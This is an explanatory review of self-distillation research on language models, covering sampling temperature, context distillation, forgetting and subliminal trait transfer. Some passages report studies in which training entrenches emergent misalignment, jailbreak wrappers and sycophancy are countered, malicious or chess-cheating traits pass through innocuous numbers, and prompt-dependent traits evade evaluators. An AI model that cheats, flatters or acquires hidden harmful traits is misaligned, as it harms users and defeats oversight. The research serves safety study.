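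The evidence is less conclusive for small gains, because a difference of one or two points can depend on the temperature at which the models are compared. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested another kind of self-distillation, in which the teacher sees extra information. After training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 1.35 points higher than the original model when both ran at a temperature of 0.6, but 1.45 points lower when both ran at 1.0.

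The proof concerns decoders that apply temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order. Every such decoder keeps some number of the model's top-ranked tokens and raises their probabilities to the same power. It can't keep a low-ranked token without also keeping every token ranked above it, and it can't flatten one part of the distribution while sharpening another.

That is correct, but the training target has the same limits. It too consists of the original model's top-ranked tokens, with their probabilities raised to a common power. So a perfect learner would only reproduce a two-stage decoder, which applies the training temperature and truncation to the original model, rescales, and then applies the evaluation temperature and truncation. This decoder uses the same settings at every position, and its cutoff adapts to locks and forks just as the training samples do. In the toy model,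 the trained version is the target by construction, so the two-stage decoder would reach the same 13.8 percent without any training.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding can match a perfect learner if training uses no truncation. They also discuss a decoder that truncates first and then applies temperature. They object that its cutoff still depends on the original model's probabilities, which may be poor, but the cutoff in the training data depends on them too.

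The temperature sweep rules out a one-stage decoder with roughly standard truncation, but not a two-stage one. A fairly decisive test would be to run Qwen3-30B-Instruct without further training, applying T = 1.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8 and then the evaluation settings. This would take little compute, but the paper does not report it.

There is some reason to expect the two-stage decoder to fall short. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compares eight decoding setups on ten models. When a model's accuracy held up as the temperature rose, no truncation method beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0 on grade-school mathematics or on a broad multiple-choice test. Although neither is a programming test and none of the setups had two stages, these results don't suggest that a better decoder would gain twelve points.

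The gibberish run is better evidence. By the multiplication rule, a perfect learner from that run, sampled at 0.9, would match the original model at T = 1.8 with the same truncation. The trained model scored 48.1 percent. If the original model's scores stay flat up to T = 1.8, it would score around 43 percent there, and the difference would have to come from imperfect learning. A real model is trained on one sample per problem and has to generalize through weights that all positions share, so it may learn something smoother and more useful than the target. Repetition could also contribute, since the instruct models trained for 2,500 steps of 32 sequences, or about eight passes over the data if each sequence held one sample. If either explanation is right, the practical claim would hold, but the theory of locks and forks would explain only part of the gain.

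### Other tasks and other laboratories

Zhang and colleagues also tested their trained models on mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores, but the smaller ones sometimes fell further. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3 to 55.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5 to 31.7 percent on writing shell commands. Llama fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent on the same AIME, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number, a habit it had evidently picked up from the training problems.

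Those are side effects of training on code. There is little evidence about training on self-samples from other subjects. Sumit and colleagues' trivia experiment used truncation alone and did not improve accuracy. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the better run began with a low sampling temperature, so a high temperature can't be recommended in general.

Even in programming, training on raw self-samples can make a model worse. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), Qwen3-4B got worse on both v5 and v6 of LiveCodeBench after training on its own unfiltered solutions, sampled at T = 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95. It improved only when it first screened the solutions for errors. Sampling at a low temperature with light truncation narrows the distribution at forks and trims it only a little at locks. The Apple account therefore gives no strong reason to expect a gain, but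 it doesn't clearly predict a loss either. Llama gained 3.5 points on v6 after training at the same temperature, though with a stricter top-p of 0.8.

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) includes simple self-distillation as a baseline. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, repairs faults in real software projects over many steps. After training on two of its own attempts at each training task, it solved 47.0 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2. This is not a true replication, because Light and colleagues sampled at T = 1 with no truncation, and the method is supposed to work by altering the sampling distribution. The gain may also well be luck, since it is only 14 tasks and a single run through 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points.

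### A test on misaligned models

Truncation can remove any improbable output, not only coding errors. In a 2026 Stanford course project, two students asked whether the method could also remove bad behavior. They started with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful text makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice until, with the add-on amplified fivefold, 17.5 percent of the model's answers to eight general questions were misaligned according to GPT-4o.

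The students then ran ten rounds of simple self-distillation with the Apple settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. In each round, the model answered 1,024 of the medical prompts and trained on its answers. The share of misaligned answers fell to 13.5 percent, and the average alignment score rose from 55 to 63 out of 100. As a control, they changed the add-on by the same amount in three random directions, which left the share at 16.5 to 17.5 percent.

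In a second experiment, they built the misalignment into the model at two strengths and trained a new add-on against it. In the mild case, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.2 to 5.8 percent, and to 0.5 percent when they amplified the add-on twentyfold. In the severe case, the share rose from 15.2 to 19.0 percent.

The students' explanation follows the Apple theory. Truncation removes rare misaligned tokens from the training samples, so the model unlearns them, but it retains those common enough to survive the cut. As evidence, the students asked the mild and severe models to choose historical dinner guests and measured the probability that the first name would be a dictator on their list. It was 0.23 percent in the mild model and 1.58 percent in the severe one.

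This is consistent with the names falling on different sides of the cutoff, but doesn't show that they do. The students also drew 50,000 samples from each model at T = 1.6, and dictators made up 0.51 percent of those from the mild model. If these samples were drawn with the truncation used in training, some of the dictators' names survived it. Otherwise, the samples aren't evidence about truncation.

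The project is small, with one base model, one judge and a single run per condition. Each percentage rests on 400 answers, so the drop from 17.5% to 13.5% and the rise in the severe case are each only about one and a half standard errors. The evidence for the fall from 10.2% to 5.8% is somewhat stronger. For now, it is safest to treat the result as a warning that someone who applies the method to a model of unknown alignment cannot tell beforehand whether it will remove the bad behavior or entrench it.

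## Learning from samples drawn under a different prompt

Changing the prompt can bring in new information, while changing the sampler only rearranges the probabilities a model already gives to its next tokens. In the earlier example, a hint moved the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and training can teach the model to give the second set of probabilities without the hint.

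Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this idea in 2021 as "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A long prompt of sample conversations made their language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. To avoid including the prompt in every request, they trained the model to give the same probabilities without it as with it. In 2022, Snell, Klein and Zhong had a model write answers with extra context and then fine-tuned it on those answers without the context. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, point out that such methods train on a fixed set of texts, so they never correct the trained model's own mistakes.

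### One model in two roles

On-policy self-distillation removes this weakness by training on text that the student writes. Three groups published versions of it in January 2026. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026), the student's prompt contains only a mathematics problem. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt also includes a reference solution and asks it to solve the problem in its own way.

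The student first writes an answer. The software then runs the model over that answer twice, once after the student's prompt and once after the teacher's. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss compares these probabilities with the student's:

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σₜ D( p_T(· | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here x is the problem, c is the extra context, y is the student's answer and |y| is its length in tokens. The average runs over problems and over answers sampled from the student. D is a divergence, in this case the forward KL. Training treats the teacher's probabilities p_T as constants and adjusts only the student's.

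With the hint above, the forward KL at that position is 0.37. The single-token variant, which takes less compute, uses log(p_T/p) as its reward, which is −1.10 for A and +0.85 for B. Both give every token its own signal, even in a wrong or unfinished answer. But the loss only measures how much the context changes the model's predictions, not whether the answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher at its initial weights. They also capped how much any single vocabulary entry could add to the loss, because the teacher and student differed more on words such as "wait" and "therefore" than on mathematical tokens. They trained three Qwen3 models and compared the method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers per problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. On three sets of competition problems, their method raised the average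 score from 37.1 to 43.4 percent for the 1.7B model (GRPO reached 37.7), from 61.2 to 63.6 for the 4B model (GRPO reached 62.7) and from 61.8 to 64.8 for the 8B model (GRPO reached 64.0).

The new method also used far less compute, since it drew one sample of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO drew eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. However, these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. After 100 steps, the 4B model scored 61.4 percent, barely above its starting point.

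### Other kinds of context

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher an expert's answer to the same question. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent of the tasks by itself and 100 percent as the teacher, with an expert's answer in its prompt.

The method can also teach facts. The team trained the model on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent to be in its original training data. The model then gave fully correct answers to 89 percent of direct questions, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid that year, it scored 98 percent, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But the teacher has to be good at using its prompt. On science questions, a 3B model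 did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14B model did seven points better.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that needs no expert. Its teacher receives a correct answer that the model itself wrote to the same problem, along with feedback such as the error messages from a failed program.

Training can also work without checking the answers for correctness. *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026) gave the teacher a document related to each question and had it answer eight times. If at least four answers agreed, the student trained on the reasoning that led to the shared answer. Otherwise it skipped the question. Accuracy without the document rose from 46.0 to 62.0 percent on held-out questions, and from 20.2 to 35.4 percent on four public mathematics benchmarks, scored by majority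 vote. The held-out set had only 50 questions, so the first gain is eight more correct answers, as judged by a larger model. The student also began as a base model with no instruction training, and part of its gain may come from learning to work step by step and finish in the required format.

Most of the improvement in GATES came from training on the teacher's text, and training on the student's own text added only a little. GATES is therefore closer to 2022's context distillation with a filter than to the method of Zhao and colleagues.

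### Does the solution teach anything?

In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested whether the extra context caused the reported gains. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, they noticed that Zhao and colleagues' teacher differs from the student in two ways. It has the solution, and it runs in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The student writes its training samples with this mode off. Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two differences separately. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores, in percent, on the same three competitions.

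| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| on | the right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| on | none | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| on | one for another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| off | the right one | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| off | none | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| off | one for another problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

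The right solution was never the best choice. The students learned to reason at length with thinking mode off, often even writing the marker that ends a block of reasoning. This is still learning from a different prompt, since Qwen3's thinking mode is switched on or off in the prompt, but the students pick up a way of working rather than the content of the solutions.

The run with thinking off and no solution is almost a placebo, because its teacher is the initial model with nearly the same prompt as the student, so there is very little to learn. It still gained 1.4 points when tested with thinking on, which suggests that picking the best checkpoint can produce a gain of about that size. The other runs gained 1.5 to 2.2 points.

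SDPO had a different problem, which was that models apparently learned to solve the particular problems they trained on and did worse on new ones. Hübotter and colleagues had reported that SDPO beat GRPO by 7.6 points on LiveCodeBench v6, but they trained and tested on the same programming problems, holding back only half of each problem's unit tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues held back half of the problems instead. On the new problems, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.7 points and SDPO lowered it by 2.5. GRPO raised Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 2.6 points and SDPO lowered it by 9.9. On the training problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 18 points, even on unit tests it had not used. Holding back problems leaves fewer to train on, which makes memorization easier, but GRPO trained on the same problems and still improved on new ones.

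They also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. On Qwen3 models, all 24 variants of Zhao and colleagues' method pointed slightly away from it. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because the first update is a poor predictor of where training ends up. Some of those variants later more than doubled the student's accuracy with thinking off.

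### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

A reference solution may teach little because it differs from the student's answer almost everywhere, including where the student is right. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, measured the signal token by token. In one entirely correct answer, a teacher with the reference solution still gave negative rewards to most tokens, because the solution used different wording and a different approach.

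They replaced it with a critique by a larger model, QwQ-32B, which received both the reference solution and the student's attempt. The critic copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. Language models tend to repeat text from their prompt, so the teacher now favored the student's correct steps, and the negative rewards clustered around the errors. The copying was essential, because when the critic only noted that a step was correct, the teacher penalized that step's tokens again.

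Qwen3-1.7B reached 35.8 percent with these critiques, 30.6 percent with reference solutions and 19.7 percent with GRPO. The 16.11-point lead over GRPO can't all be due to the feedback, since the teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues. The comparison with reference solutions is fairer because both teachers used thinking mode. Critiques led reference solutions by 5.27 points, which is between one and two problems on the 30-problem test, and Kara and Ersoy chose the best checkpoint for each method on those same problems. The token-level explanation is persuasive, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

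### Why reasoning models can get worse

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models on samples the student generated with thinking mode on, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, Qwen3-8B from 63.5 to 57.8 and OLMo-7B-Think from 61.2 to 60.4. When they trained Qwen3-4B on samples generated with thinking off, its score stayed the same.

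The harm appeared when the models had room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before or better. With 32,000 or more, they wrote much shorter answers than the original models and lost the benefit of the extra room. The 4,096-token cap on training samples does not seem to explain this, because Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2 percent when it learned from the larger Qwen3-8B under the same cap. When that teacher was given the solutions, Qwen3-1.7B instead scored 35.0 percent, below its score before training.

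A teacher that has the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives low probability to words like "wait", "but" and "maybe". In one answer that ended up correct, the student wrote "but" at a point where the teacher gave that word a probability about 300,000 times lower than the student did. Training then discourages the word, although a student without the solution needs to catch its own mistakes. After training with the larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.8 times per thousand tokens if the teacher had no solution and 2.5 times if it had one. In the previous section's terms, the solution turns forks into locks. Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that discouraging these words causes the drop in accuracy.

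A teacher given only the final answer did less damage than one given a full solution. This may be why Shenfeld and colleagues, whose demonstrations contained no reasoning, could improve a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, from 31.2 to 43.7 percent on medical questions. The model's answers became only about 9 percent shorter.

### How the choice of divergence can drain entropy

A student can't copy a teacher exactly if the teacher's predictions depend on text that the student doesn't have. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the direction of the KL divergence matters precisely when the student's and teacher's distributions differ a lot. If the student can match the teacher, both directions lead to the same result.

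Suppose that A and B are correct answers, C is wrong, and the student gives them the usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. As in SDPO, the teacher's prompt contains a correct answer that the student wrote, which is A two thirds of the time and B one third. Suppose the teacher mostly repeats the answer in its prompt, giving probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) after A and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) after B. The student must fit both cases with one distribution.

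Under forward KL, the best compromise is the ordinary average of the two, (0.66, 0.33, 0.01), so A stays twice as likely as B. Under reverse KL, the best compromise is a weighted geometric average:

p*(y) ∝ exp( E_c[ log p_T(y | x, c) ] )

This gives (0.79, 0.17, 0.04), so A is now 4.6 times as likely as B. Because of the logarithm, a low probability from even one teacher greatly reduces an answer's probability, and B gets its low probability in the more common case. If the next round of demonstrations comes from the new student and the teacher responds to them as before, the ratio of A to B rises to about 19. A reward for correct answers would be the same for A and B, and ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at two.

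*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives a more general form of the reverse-KL result and looks for its effects in real models. On science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 72.7 percent on pass@1 and 78.7 percent on pass@16 after SDPO-style training, compared with 71.9 and 83.6 percent after GRPO. The questions are multiple-choice, so varied guessing alone can raise pass@16.

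A second task gives cleaner evidence. A small model had to find routes through a graph with both short and long correct routes. The self-distilled model used fewer kinds of routes than the GRPO model, and it failed almost completely on graphs where the easy routes were not enough. Varied demonstrations from other models did not help.

Zucchet and Linderman varied the divergence. When Olmo-3-7B-Instruct trained on chemistry questions with reverse KL, its entropy collapsed. It also collapsed when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, because any entropy the student lost was also lost from the teacher. A slowly updated teacher prevented the collapse, as did a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL. In a separate experiment with a larger teacher, the direction of the KL affected entropy two to three times as much as the source of the samples, and on-policy samples kept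 entropy slightly higher. Each setting had only one run, but the pattern held for three teachers.

Forward KL has the opposite tendency. At convergence, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining KL divergence between them. This can be useful in self-distillation, because the extra context usually makes the teacher more certain than the student. Zhao and colleagues found that forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7 to 43.9 percent after 50 steps, while reverse KL raised it only to 37.5. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but got the best results with forward KL. Their gains held for up to 128 attempts per question, which suggests that the answers had not become much less varied.

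Entropy per token is only a rough guide to variety, because a model can vary its wording a great deal and still reach the same answer every time. In the science experiment of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16.

### On-policy data and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues designed their method mainly to reduce forgetting. They trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With on-policy self-distillation, the model largely kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, each skill declined as soon as training switched to the next. Their method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because the model had to generate new samples throughout training.

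*RL's Razor*, an earlier paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), offers an explanation. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Many distributions can solve a task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one near the original model's because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives, while fine-tuning on outside text can lead to one arbitrarily far away.

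In a small image-recognition experiment, a network trained with supervision on a solution constructed to have the smallest possible divergence forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. On-policy data therefore seems to help because it keeps the model close to where it started, and other ways of staying close may work too.

This also helps explain why self-samples from the initial model were not enough to prevent forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, since those samples stay fixed while the student changes. A teacher with a demonstration in its prompt also provides a target close to the original model. On the tool-use task, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

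A model can still lose abilities when it is trained on its own current samples. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on chemistry questions with SDPO, its chemistry score rose from 41.3 to 77.7 percent, but its materials science score fell from 59.0 to 36.0. GRPO, which also used the model's own current samples, raised chemistry to 68.9 percent and did not harm materials science. One likely reason is that GRPO only chooses among the model's answers, while the SDPO teacher can push the model toward a different way of writing at every token.

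### Training a model to ignore part of its prompt

When the goal is to teach a behavior, the extra context can be an instruction. Ye and colleagues took system prompts that others had optimized for answering medical questions and for classifying unsafe text, and trained models to act as if they had been given those prompts.

Consistency training reverses the arrangement by giving the student the longer prompt. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They added text to a plain prompt that should make no difference to the answer, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer or a wrapper meant to avoid a refusal. The model answered the plain prompt, and they trained it to give the same answer to the manipulative one. Suppose B is the right answer, and the plain prompt gives answers A, B and C probabilities of (0.2,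 0.7, 0.1). If a user's hint at A changes these to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), training moves them back toward the original values.

Another version of the method trains the model to match its internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, by about the same amount. Training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. Since the answers come from the current model, developers don't need a stored set of ideal responses, which might reflect an older policy or a weaker model.

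The method relies on the model answering the plain prompt well. If that answer is wrong or harmful, training will teach the model to give the same answer to the manipulative prompt. The method also relies on the added text being irrelevant, because a model that learned to ignore everything users say about their own views would miss real corrections.

A student can also pick up unintended habits from its teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some of their student models began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" because the teacher's prompt contained a text, even though the students' prompts did not. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this. These phrases are visible in the samples, but a teacher can also pass on traits through text that never mentions them.

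## Traits passed on by samples that do not mention them

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published the work in 2026. The effect is strongest between copies of the same model, so it applies directly to training a model on its own samples.

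### The experiment and its control

The teacher usually gets its trait from a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats." In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a typical request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers. The teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. They fine-tune the student, the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers, and then ask for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings.

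Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. The resulting student models named cats in 3 to 87 percent of their answers, depending on the training method.

Teachers can pass on worse traits in the same way. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that Cloud's team also used teachers that gave malicious answers. The team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers.

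The main control uses a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this control with a skill. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer general instructions. A Nemotron model counted letters correctly 9.8 percent of the time before training on those answers and 9.5 percent after. It reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting, so it could learn the task.

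With a shared base model, Dubiński and colleagues transferred several traits that are more complex than a favorite animal:

| What the teacher had learned | Text the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting letters | answers to general instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (original model) |
| answering in French after a female name | numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (same student, male names) |
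| cheating at chess | numbers | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (original model) |
| predicting a small random neural network | word lists and general answers | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 (best linear formula) |

The last row gives the share of variation in the network's outputs that the predictions explain. For every row except letter counting, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When trained only on sampled tokens, the student learned nothing about the random network except the answer format. The French habit did pass through sampled tokens, but it took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17 percent.

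### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student cannot move away from its teacher's trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar one-step case.

Teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, for instance one that rewards naming owls, and this moves its weights by Δ. Because the step is small, the teacher's outputs on any other inputs change by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The student, still at θ₀, then takes one small gradient step toward the teacher's new outputs. With a squared-error loss, that step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's step is

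Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step either points partly in the direction of the teacher's step or is perpendicular to it, whatever the inputs. The teacher's step followed the negative gradient of the owl loss, so to first order the student's step cannot increase that loss.

An example in which the teacher and student each have two weights, all starting at zero, shows why the shared start matters. Let a model's owl score be w₂ and its number output be w₁ + 2w₂. The teacher raises its w₂ by 0.1, which changes its number output to 0.2. A student that takes a step of size 0.1 toward 0.2 changes its weights by (0.02, 0.04), so its owl score rises by 0.04 even though it saw only the number. If the number output were w₁ − 2w₂ in both models, the teacher's output would be −0.2 and the student's owl score would still rise by 0.04, because the two minus signs cancel.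 But if the teacher has the plus sign and the student has the minus sign, the student's owl score falls by 0.04. Whether the signs match in unrelated models is a matter of chance, so the student's owl score could rise or fall.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the transfer, which can be zero. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers as teachers to confuse trousers with sandals while still reading handwritten digits correctly. They then trained students only on the teachers' digit outputs. A narrow fully connected network picked up the confusion at about 41 percent of the teacher's rate, and a convolutional network picked up almost none of it. In the convolutional network, the relevant part of Δ hardly affected the digit outputs.

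Real training also takes thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. In a related experiment by Zhang and Chen, students at first learned more as the teacher moved further from the starting point, and then less. More fundamentally, the theorem does not literally cover the best-known experiment, in which the teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. The theorem could apply approximately if a prompt acts like a small change to the weights.

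### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, α is a scaling constant and r is the rank, which limits how many directions the matrix can change in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students at many ranks on 10,000 examples. Transfer rose with rank and then fell, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for owls. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

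Feng and colleagues showed that the rise and fall came from using one learning rate for every rank. Low ranks need larger learning rates in this setup. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer of the trait was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. Training all the weights also transferred the trait with 500,000 examples. At the higher ranks, two passes over 25,800 different examples produced more transfer than 40 passes over 10,000.

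LoRA isn't necessary, but it greatly reduces the data needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a constrained student can't easily memorize the sequences, so it finds a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as "love cats". They support this with a rank-256 student that barely acquired the trait from 10,000 examples but acquired it strongly when they penalized large weight changes. They chose each learning rate for the strongest transfer, which is a fair way to test whether transfer is possible but overstates how much transfer an ordinary training run would produce.

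Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context, and this finding still stands. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 12.9 percent with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same prompt as in training, so they did not test this dependence. An evaluator who uses a different prompt from the one in training could easily miss the trait.

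### One direction or something richer?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how the trait passes from teacher to student. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. The researchers measured the average change that a trait prompt made to the teacher's activations, and found that training on the teacher's numbers moved the student's activations in a similar direction.

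They then removed this direction from the teacher's activations while keeping the prompt, and the resulting numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. The numbers did transmit it when they dropped the prompt and steered the model along the direction instead. In the trained student, undoing the change along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait, but a sizable part remained, and they don't claim that the direction explains everything.

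The account explains why some traits fail to transfer. Steering could not make Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs as its favorite animal, and students of teachers that preferred those animals did not acquire the preference. The account also explains why the teacher and student must share a base model, since a direction that means "cats" affects number predictions differently in each model.

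Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer needs low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer, which scales the step for each weight separately. Feng and colleagues achieved transfer without either one by using more data. Their result shows that these conditions are not necessary, but it doesn't contradict the central idea, because even a change to all the weights can have the same effect as adding one vector to the activations.

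The skills in *Beyond Owls* are harder to explain with a single steering vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8 percent accuracy, compared with 59.8 percent for the best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, the vector scored zero and the student 11.1 percent. For the random network, the vector and student did equally well on ordinary inputs, but when the team shifted every input by one half, the vector's score fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. However, their vector acted at one layer and only on the last token of the prompt, which is more restrictive than the steering that Blank and colleagues used on their students. Both groups could be right if a single direction can pass on simple preferences but not skills.

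### Related traits

A student may also acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 combinations of teacher and setting, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. That count compares each student with the untrained model rather than with a student of a neutral teacher, so part of it may be drift that any training on such data would cause. There is better evidence that gains cluster among similar traits, since this pattern remains after a correction for shared shifts.

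This fits the steering account fairly well, because a direction for emerald should also point toward green. When Zhao and Zhong steered the original model with each teacher's direction, the effects correlated with the students' gains at 0.35 to 0.80 across four kinds of trait. An older explanation, from Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, is that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, so raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Measures based on entangled numbers did worse in the same settings, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.28.

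Students sometimes pick up the subject of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked students which animal they loved. Students of a cat-loving teacher named cats 42 percent of the time and students of a cat-hating teacher 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named 65 percent of the time and students of a crimson-hating teacher 3 percent. A test that only looks for the teacher's exact preference can therefore miss a change or misdescribe it.

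Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction is the general mechanism or only the mechanism for simple traits. Blank and colleagues undid the change in their students along a single direction. Repeating this on two other kinds of student could settle much of the disagreement. One would have all its weights trained on 500,000 examples, and the other would have learned to count letters. If the intervention removed the cat preference but left most of the counting skill, the mechanism would depend on the trait. If it removed neither, the single direction would look like a by-product of low-rank training. The French habit would be a poor test case, because Dubiński and colleagues also created a teacher with that habit using only a steering vector.

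### What this means for self-samples

An unmodified model has no new trait to pass on to its own copy. Δ in the theorem is then zero, consistent with the zero average gradient for exact self-samples. In the controls, training on the original Qwen model's answers left letter counting at 26.6 percent, close to the 27.3 before training, and students of unaltered chess players cheated no more than the original model did. Some drift is still possible, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities of animals shifted even when the teacher had no preference. The right baseline for detecting transmission is therefore a student trained on an unmodified copy's samples, rather than the original model without further training.

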